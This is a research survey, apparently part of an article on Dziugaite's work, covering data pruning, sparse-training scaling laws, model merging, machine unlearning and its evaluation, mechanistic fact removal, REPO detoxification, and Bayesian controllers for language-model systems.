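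The original version of the Data Diet paper also claimed that GraNd could pick out useful examples at initialization, before any training. Andreas Kirsch heard Dziugaite speak about the work at his Oxford laboratory and suggested that this score might simply track the norm of an image's pixel values. In *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?* (2023), he repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with an updated copy of the original code and with a separate implementation. EL2N worked as reported, and so did GraNd after some training. At initialization, however, GraNd was strongly correlated with the input norm and did no better than dropping examples at random.

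Kirsch traced the discrepancy to Flax, the software library used in the original experiments. When the code tried to load the network saved at step 0, Flax treated the zero as a missing value and loaded the latest saved network instead, so the supposedly untrained networks had already been trained. The library's developers had fixed the bug in April 2021, but Paul and colleagues did not know about it and had not rerun their experiments. They could still reproduce their original numbers with the old software, which is consistent with the bug being the cause.

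They accepted the finding and issued a corrected version of the paper, in which they credit Kirsch and acknowledge that scores at initialization do not perform well. Its discussion section still refers to pruning "sometimes even at initialization". The main result on dropping half of CIFAR-10 was replicated.

### What pruned language models lose

A single accuracy figure may not show which abilities a smaller network has lost. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) separately tested language models' recall of facts from training and their in-context learning, which means using information supplied in the prompt. They removed weights from six models with up to 33 billion weights, using methods that need no retraining. The table shows how much they could remove before average accuracy on four of the models fell by more than 5% of its original value.

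| Task | Weights removed |
|---|---|
| Answer trivia questions from memory (TriviaQA) | 30% |
| Answer web questions from memory (WebQuestions) | 40% |
| Answer trivia questions with a relevant text in the prompt | 50% |
| Answer search queries with a relevant text in the prompt | 60% |
| Give the prompt's made-up answer in place of the true one | 70% |
| Learn a linear classifier or small neural network from examples in the prompt | 60% |
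| Learn a decision tree from examples in the prompt | 70% |

The made-up answers give the clearest test of whether a model reads from the prompt, because a model answering from memory would get them wrong. Choosing a smaller model from the same family had a similar effect to pruning. Going from 30 billion weights to 13 billion lowered accuracy by more than 5% on questions answered from memory, while a model with 6.7 billion was good enough when the prompt contained the relevant text.

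Jin and colleagues conjectured that the weights needed to store facts grow with the number of facts, whereas one small general mechanism may serve many kinds of in-context learning. They did not test this directly. In LLaMA-13B, they compared pruning the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text, with pruning the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Removing 60% of the feed-forward weights reduced accuracy on trivia by 14% more than removing 60% of the attention weights. The feed-forward cut was also larger, because those layers have more weights, but the two cuts harmed in-context learning about equally. This result may help researchers locate a fact in order to remove it.

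These experiments pruned finished models, and retraining might have restored some of the facts. The researchers suggested giving a small model a search tool and letting it read facts from the prompt.

### A scaling law for sparse training

Iterative pruning with rewinding takes far too much computation for a large language model, because it repeats the training many times. In *The Journey Matters* (2025), Jin, Humayun and colleagues pruned during a single training run instead. After trying many schedules, they recommended removing weights between 25% and 75% of the way through the training computation. That schedule came within 0.01 of the lowest loss in their main comparison.

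To predict the result, they adapted the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula for a language model's loss that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted to ordinary dense models, in which every weight stays active. The new version is

L = A/N̄^a + B/D^b + E,

where D is the number of training tokens (pieces of text), and A, B, E, a and b are constants fitted to experiments. The only change is that N̄ is the average number of active weights over the whole run, whereas the original formula uses a fixed number.

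Suppose a model starts with 100 million weights. It keeps them all for the first 10% of its training steps, shrinks to 20 million over the next 40%, with an average of about 50 million along the way, and stays at 20 million for the remaining 50%. Then

N̄ = 0.1 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.5 × 20 = 40 million.

The law predicts that the sparse model will reach the same loss as a dense model with 40 million weights trained on the same text. Both need the same computation, but the sparse model ends up half the size. These steps match the recommended schedule because the three phases use 25%, 50% and 25% of the computation.

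The formula fitted 30 training runs with an average error of 0.016 in the loss. In a larger test, a model that began with 1.14 billion weights and ended with half of them scored 2.44 on held-out text, where lower is better. A dense model with the same average size scored 2.46 and finished with 1.34 times as many weights. Earlier work by Frantar and colleagues needed additional terms for sparsity, so using the average size simplifies the formula considerably.

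The savings would come when people use the model. Jin and colleagues calculated that sparse training could cut total lifetime computation by 31% at the same loss for a model that processes 100 trillion tokens after training. The model in their example averages 28 billion weights during training and ends with 14 billion, well above the sizes they tested. The calculation also assumes hardware that can skip zeros scattered through the network. Their own hardware could not do this, so they had to multiply by the zeros, and at 80% sparsity the real computation was up to five times the figure in their analysis.

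### Model merging

Linear mode connectivity has since become useful in model merging, which combines copies of one pretrained model, each fine-tuned for a different task, into a single model of the original size without further training. The simplest method averages the weights of these "experts". This can work because the experts share most of their training and so tend to lie in one connected low-loss region. Connectivity is less certain here than in the original experiments, where both copies learned the same task.

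Horoi, Wolf and colleagues, including Dziugaite, found in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) that better experts often do not make a better merged model. They fine-tuned an image model on eight tasks and a language model on seven, for between 2 and 2,048 steps, and merged the resulting experts by several methods. The paper first circulated as *Less is More: Undertraining Experts Improves Model Upcycling*.

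The image experts' accuracy rose from 88.4% at 256 steps to 90.0% at 2,048. But under task arithmetic, which adds up the experts' changes to the original weights and rescales the sum, the merged image model's accuracy fell from 72.7% to 69.8%, and the merged language model's fell from 73.7% to 70.1%. Accuracy with most of the other merging methods also peaked well before training ended. Plain averaging of fully fine-tuned models did not get worse with longer training, but it was usually less accurate overall.

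Horoi and colleagues used EL2N scores to find out why. After the first 100 steps, the hardest 10% of the images accounted for more than half of the training loss. The link between EL2N and memorization is uncertain, because they cite a rank correlation of 0.78 while the Data Diet paper had found none on CIFAR-100. This makes their more direct measurement of memorization valuable. They trained 40 models per dataset with different examples left out, then compared confidence in each example's correct label between models trained with that example and models trained without it. For hard examples the difference grew from 0.21 at 256 steps to 0.45 at 2,048, while for easy ones it never exceeded 0.01.

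Over the same period, the experts' changes to the weights increasingly conflicted, and merging mostly destroyed what they had learned about hard examples. But leaving those examples out of training made the merged models worse, so some memorization is useful. Stopping each expert when its accuracy on held-out data levelled off worked better. With one such rule, the language experts needed 269 steps on average. Merging them with a method called TIES gave 77.0% accuracy, compared with 72.2% when they were trained for 2,048 steps. The researchers recommend that developers publish intermediate versions of their models as well as the final one.

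Merging can still fail badly when the tasks are very different. In *NestedVLA*, Du and Lin (2026) merged three robot-control models that came from the same base model. On their own, the models succeeded 80.5% of the time on average. Averaging their weights reduced this to 14.8%, and the best existing merging method reached 25.6%. Du and Lin reached 66.7% by keeping the skills separate and using a second network to generate part of the weight changes for whichever task the robot has to do.

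## Unlearning and safety: removing data and harmful behaviour from trained models

Unlearning aims to remove the influence of specific data or a specific behaviour from a trained model, whereas pruning makes a language model lose facts as a side effect. The target might be the photographs of a person who has asked for their deletion, a batch of mislabelled records, or a tendency to produce abusive text. Deleting the unwanted examples and retraining from scratch is the obvious method, but it is too expensive to repeat for every request to a large model. Training models that memorize nothing may also be impossible, since Attias and colleagues proved that in some problems every data-efficient learner must reveal many of its training examples.

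### Retraining as the standard

Researchers usually judge unlearning by how closely it imitates retraining. Let D be the training set, S the forget set, and D∖S the retain set. A is the training procedure, and U is the unlearning procedure, which starts from the trained model A(D). Both retraining and unlearning involve chance, so each produces a distribution over possible models. U is (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set R of possible models,

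Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ,

and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. In words, no outcome is much more likely after unlearning than after retraining, or the other way round. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, for instance, no outcome can be more than about 11% likelier under one than under the other. If both numbers are zero, the two distributions are identical. The condition is modelled on differential privacy, which Dziugaite and Roy had used to let a PAC-Bayes prior depend on the data.

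A model can meet this standard and still label the forget set correctly. If a retrained model labels a deleted photograph correctly because it was trained on many similar ones, the unlearned model should too.

### The NeurIPS competition

In *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), which Dziugaite co-authored, Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues report on the first unlearning competition at NeurIPS, which they ran from September to November 2023. Nearly 1,200 teams took part according to the abstract, and 1,121 according to the detailed count at the close. Each team started with a network trained to sort photographs of faces into ten age groups, and had to make it unlearn all the photographs of certain people, about 2% of the training set. Teams submitted code without seeing the data or the models, and it had to run in roughly a fifth of the time that retraining takes.

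The organizers ran each entry 512 times and compared the results with 512 retrained networks. For each forgotten photograph, they recorded every network's confidence in the correct age group, then searched for the cut-off, or pair of cut-offs, that best separated the unlearned networks from the retrained ones. The error rates of this test give an estimate of ε:

ε = max{ln((1 − δ − FPR)/FNR), ln((1 − δ − FNR)/FPR)},

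where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. If δ is negligible and the best test is wrong 10% of the time in each direction, ε is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If it is wrong half the time, it is only guessing, and ε is zero. Each photograph earned points that halved with every additional 0.5 of ε. The organizers averaged the points and multiplied the average by two ratios, the unlearned network's accuracy on the retain set and on the test set, each divided by the retrained network's.

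Most entries first damaged the network, for example by resetting some layers or adding noise, and then repaired it by training on the retain set. Several of the seven leading entries the organizers studied beat existing methods. The entry with the best forgetting score pruned 99% of the weights, and it also took the largest penalty for reduced accuracy. On a second dataset, of handwritten characters, only some of the leading entries beat existing methods after light tuning.

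Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the entrants, who had been improving their code against this particular score. Yet the more common measure, the difference in average accuracy on the forget set between the unlearned and retrained networks, was a poor substitute, because methods with similar differences could have very different forgetting scores. Careful evaluation takes a lot of computing, however. The fullest version needs 1,024 retrained networks for each of up to 20 repetitions, and having to run it for every new request would defeat the purpose of unlearning. Versions that needed less computing mostly gave the same ranking, but the one that needed the least, which the competition had used, scored one of the top entries too low.

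### What stays inside the network

The competition tested only the networks' outputs. A network can appear to have forgotten an image on that test while its intermediate layers still respond differently to it than to an image the network has never seen. Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Unlearning via Representation Erasure Using Domain Adversarial Training*, tried to remove this difference directly with a method called SURE. It attaches a small second network to an image classifier's internal representations, the lists of numbers from which the classifier computes its label. The second network learns to distinguish forget-set images from new images of the same kind. The classifier receives that network's gradients with their sign reversed, so its representations change to make the two groups harder to tell apart. At the same time, the classifier trains on the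 retain set to preserve its accuracy.

In one comparison, SURE's accuracy on the forget set was within 1.0 percentage point of a retrained network's, while three other methods were 2.0 to 4.2 points away. One of them, L1-Sparse, was closer than SURE on the retained images (0.03 points away, against 0.46). SURE also did better in tests of whether forgotten images could be identified from the network's internal representations.

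Further training can also reverse unlearning. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, including Dziugaite (2025), studied image classifiers whose accuracy on the forget set had fallen to about 50% after unlearning. Training the classifiers further, without any of the forgotten examples, brought that accuracy back to nearly 100%. The researchers could predict how well a network resisted this recovery from the distance between its weights before and after unlearning, and from whether the two versions were linearly mode connected. They used this finding to design methods that resisted recovery better than earlier ones.

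Some examples also take longer to remove than others. Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, gave a theoretical reason for this, for the simple method of continuing to train on the retain set alone. They calculate a privacy loss P for each example from the size of its gradients during training. P is an upper limit on how different the distribution of trained models would be without that example. For gradient descent with added noise, they proved that a sufficient number of unlearning steps is

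k ≥ a ln((bP + c)/τ),

where a, b and c are constants and τ is the allowed distance from retraining, less a part that more steps cannot remove. Because of the logarithm, an example with ten times the privacy loss needs roughly a fixed number of additional steps, and not ten times as many.

The theorem assumes noise that ordinary SGD does not add, but the prediction also held for SGD on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. When unlearning groups of 1,000 images, the network took longer to come within 5% of the retrained networks if the group had a higher average privacy loss. EL2N, the score from the Data Diet paper, ranked images similarly with less computation, though the images with the highest privacy loss were harder to remove than those with the highest EL2N scores. Before unlearning, the loss barrier between the trained network and a retrained one was also larger for the images with the highest privacy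 loss. After unlearning, the barrier was about as low as the one between two retrained networks.

The proof covers removing only one example. The existing bounds for groups were too loose to distinguish forget sets that clearly differed in difficulty. Sepahvand and colleagues therefore used averages in their experiments and left a tight analysis of groups as an open problem.

### Removing examples and removing a behaviour

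Retraining without the forget set is a sensible standard for a request to delete someone's photographs. It makes less sense when the aim is to stop a model from producing toxic text and the forget set contains only a few examples, because a model retrained without them would learn the same behaviour from the rest of its data.

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, which Dziugaite did not co-author, that the term "unlearning" is used for two different problems. They call the first "untraining", which aims for A(D∖S), the model retrained without the given examples S. They reserve "unlearning" for removing a behaviour of which S is only a sample. Its target is A(D∖S_full), where S_full contains every training example of that behaviour. If the model has not memorized the examples in S, untraining may require no change, while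 unlearning the behaviour may require a large one. The two targets are the same if S already contains every example of the behaviour.

The choice affects how researchers should test a method. If a test cannot detect whether the forget set was in the training data, that is good evidence of untraining, but the model may still have the dangerous ability those examples illustrated. Methods built for untraining have also failed badly at removing the effect of all the corrupted data when researchers had identified only part of it. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that the existing terms "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning" do not make the distinction clear, because researchers use them loosely, sometimes for the method and sometimes for its result.

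Their definition of unlearning is a sketch, and in practice nobody can list every example of a behaviour in a large training set. Some abilities, such as detecting edges in images, come from so many examples that no natural S_full exists.

By these definitions, most of Dziugaite's work on image classifiers is about untraining: the competition, the privacy-loss paper and the study of tamper resistance. SURE is too, except in tests where the forget set is an entire class and the two problems coincide. Her two papers on language models are about unlearning, because their goal is to remove a fact or a behaviour even in forms that the forget set does not contain.

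### Locating and removing facts

Jin and colleagues' pruning experiments had suggested that language models rely on their feed-forward layers to recall facts. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues, with Dziugaite as senior author, tested whether changing only certain feed-forward layers removes a fact more thoroughly. They used Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and two sets of facts: the sports of 1,567 athletes, and CounterFact, a more varied set of statements, each paired with a false alternative.

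Earlier studies had found that a model recalls a fact in two stages. In the lookup stage, feed-forward layers add information about an athlete, including their sport, to the representation of the athlete's name. In the extraction stage, later components carry that information to the end of the prompt and turn it into an answer.

To find the lookup layers for athletes, the researchers trained a simple classifier after each layer to predict the sport from the model's activations. Accuracy rose steeply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B and between layers 2 and 8 in the other two models, so they chose the feed-forward parts of those layers. This method would not work for CounterFact, whose answers do not fall into a few categories, so there they disturbed one connection at a time and measured the change in the model's preference for the right answer. They first identified the components that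 act directly on the output, which they took to be the extraction stage, and then chose the feed-forward layers with the largest effect through those components.

They confined the edit to the chosen layers by freezing all other weights. The training loss has three parts. The first either replaces the fact with a false one or makes the right answer less likely, the second preserves the remaining facts, and the third preserves performance on general text. For comparison, they ran the same training on the whole model, on all feed-forward layers, and on components chosen by causal tracing and attribution patching, two automated methods that rank components by their effect on the output.

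The table gives the accuracy of models after training to forget which athletes play basketball. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge.

| Part of the model edited | Basketball, usual wording | Basketball, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
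| All feed-forward layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

The multiple-choice questions show that the models edited with the two automated methods still have most of the facts, even though nearly every method seems to work with the usual wording. A model that had never learned the answer would have to guess among the four sports offered and would score about 25%, so the 11% for the lookup layers may mean that the model avoids the right answer.

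In a related test, the researchers edited the model to associate some athletes with a false sport, and only the edits to the lookup layers carried over well to multiple-choice questions. Recovery tests brought back up to 63% of the original answers after edits guided by causal tracing, but about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Editing the whole model, or all feed-forward layers, was also competitive in those tests. On CounterFact, no more than 7% of the original answers returned after any method, so the test was too weak to distinguish between the methods.

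The automated methods needed to change far fewer weights to make a model fail on the usual wording. Guo and colleagues attribute this to where those weights are, because ranking components by their effect on the output favours the extraction stage. For one set of CounterFact facts, attribution patching selected 60% of the extraction stage's feed-forward weights and only 9% of the lookup stage's. A small change in the extraction stage can break one route from the fact to the answer, but the fact remains in the model's representations, and a differently worded question can reach it by another route. Classifiers trained on the activations supported this account, as they could still identify the original sport from the early layers with almost perfect accuracy after edits guided by the automated methods.

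Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) had earlier raised doubts about the whole approach in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They used causal tracing to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, and then edited each fact at several layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, stronger tracing results were associated with slightly less successful edits.

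Like Hase and colleagues, Guo and colleagues found no advantage in causal tracing, which did no better than editing the whole model. But the two studies measured success differently. Hase and colleagues mainly measured whether the model gave the new answer to the original prompt, and edits did this almost perfectly at every layer they tested except the last. Guo and colleagues found the same on their standard prompts, and editing the lookup layers had an advantage only with new wording and in recovery tests. The later result is therefore compatible with the earlier one. It supports the narrower claim that locating the lookup stage can make an edit more robust, though this evidence rests on layers chosen by hand and a modest lead over editing the whole model.

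### REPO: removing toxic language

A model can produce toxic language after almost any prompt, not just as the answer to a specific question. The February 2026 paper by Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues adapts SURE to this problem with Representation Erasure-based Preference Optimization (REPO). REPO uses prompts that each have a nontoxic and a toxic continuation, and combines two losses.

The retain loss keeps the model's behaviour on nontoxic text close to the original. At each token it measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's probabilities for the next token and the edited model's, and then averages over the text. The erasure loss comes from a small discriminator attached to the last block of the model, which estimates for each token the probability that it belongs to a toxic continuation. The language model minimizes

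αL_retain − (1 − α)L_erasure,

while the discriminator minimizes L_erasure, its own classification error. The minus sign means that the language model learns to make toxic and nontoxic tokens look alike to the discriminator, and α sets the balance between the two aims. A language model computes its next-token probabilities from this last representation. If the representation after toxic text matches the one after harmless text, the model should have no more reason to continue in a toxic way.

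An automated classifier scored the toxicity of the models' text from 0 to 1. On prompts like those in training, REPO reduced GPT-2 Small's score from 0.28 to 0.096. Negative preference optimization (NPO), which makes unwanted text less probable, came next at 0.139. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred text relative to unwanted text, reached 0.151. Representation misdirection (RMU), which pushes the representations of unwanted text in random directions, reached 0.153. Applying SURE's objective to the same model reduced the score only to 0.202.

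The researchers then tried to bring the toxic behaviour back in GPT-2 Medium and Gemma 2B. The table shows scores on a separate set of prompts, before and after whichever of four recovery tests restored the most toxic behaviour. The original GPT-2 Medium scored 0.513 and the original Gemma 2B scored 0.486. Circuit Breakers is another method that changes internal representations.

| Method | GPT-2 Medium, before | GPT-2 Medium, after | Gemma 2B, before | Gemma 2B, after |
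|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPO | 0.206 | 0.308 | 0.215 | 0.257 |
| NPO | 0.230 | 0.377 | 0.439 | 0.472 |
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.660 | 0.244 | 0.304 |
| RMU | 0.363 | 0.525 | 0.356 | 0.579 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.332 | 0.678 | 0.412 | 0.428 |

REPO had the lowest score in every test, though in the test that affected it most on GPT-2 Medium, it scored only slightly lower than DPO (0.308 versus 0.315). Gemma 2B's MMLU accuracy was 41.8% before REPO and 42.2% after, so detoxification did not reduce its general knowledge.

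REPO's changes were concentrated on the toxic tokens and in the later layers. When the discriminator was given averages over short stretches of text instead of single tokens, the changes spread to other tokens and the results got worse, which supports the decision to work token by token. But these are small models, GPT-2 dates from 2019, and a score of about 0.2 means that toxicity was reduced, not eliminated. It is unknown whether the method works on models as large as those companies now deploy.

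### Stated views

Dziugaite's public statements on unlearning and safety come from a talk and from co-authored papers, none of which sets out her views on AI risk in general or on governance. Dziugaite (2024) says in the abstract of *The dynamics of memorization and generalization in deep learning*, a talk at the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics, that removing memorization entirely may not be feasible. She proposes instead to limit unwanted memorization by choosing training data better and unlearning efficiently, and to examine whether pruning can selectively remove memorized examples.

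Two of the papers include warnings about misuse. According to the competition report, the same techniques could remove good examples and leave a model more toxic, or remove a language model's defences. Mohammadi Sepahvand and her co-authors say in REPO's impact statement that preference optimization can make models safer, but that its effect depends strongly on "whose preferences are being optimized".

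In the May 2026 position paper, Papamarkou and 29 co-authors consider systems containing language models, in which a controller decides which model or tool to call, when to stop, and when to ask a person. They argue that these decisions should be consistent with Bayesian reasoning. The controller should assign probabilities to the facts that matter for the task, update them as evidence arrives, and choose the action with the best expected result.

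Suppose a controller estimates that some generated code has an 80% chance of being correct, that releasing faulty code would cost 100, and that a test which reliably catches faults costs 5. Releasing the code untested has an expected cost of 20, so the test is worth running. If other evidence had raised the probability to 97%, the expected cost would be 3, and the controller should skip the test.

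The language models themselves need not be Bayesian, in their view. A model's probabilities for the next word are a poor guide to its uncertainty about the task, since it may be unsure how to phrase an answer it is confident about. The authors respond to three alternatives:

- **Make the language model itself Bayesian.** This is still too expensive, they say, and even a Bayesian model would need something to weigh the costs of different actions.
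- **Rely on prompts and fixed workflows.** They accept that this works well for short, low-stakes tasks, and that there is little evidence so far that it performs worse for lack of explicit probabilities. They expect it to struggle as tasks get longer and errors more costly.
- **Use another decision method**, such as reinforcement learning or planning for the worst case. They think the Bayesian approach is better when a system has to weigh the value of more information against its cost, or decide when to hand over to a person.

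They also acknowledge that the controller may misjudge how reliable a model's messages are, and that repeated calls to similar tools can look like independent evidence when they are not. Their remedies include checking the probabilities against real outcomes and referring doubtful cases to a person. The paper offers examples and design patterns, which they do not present as complete algorithms.
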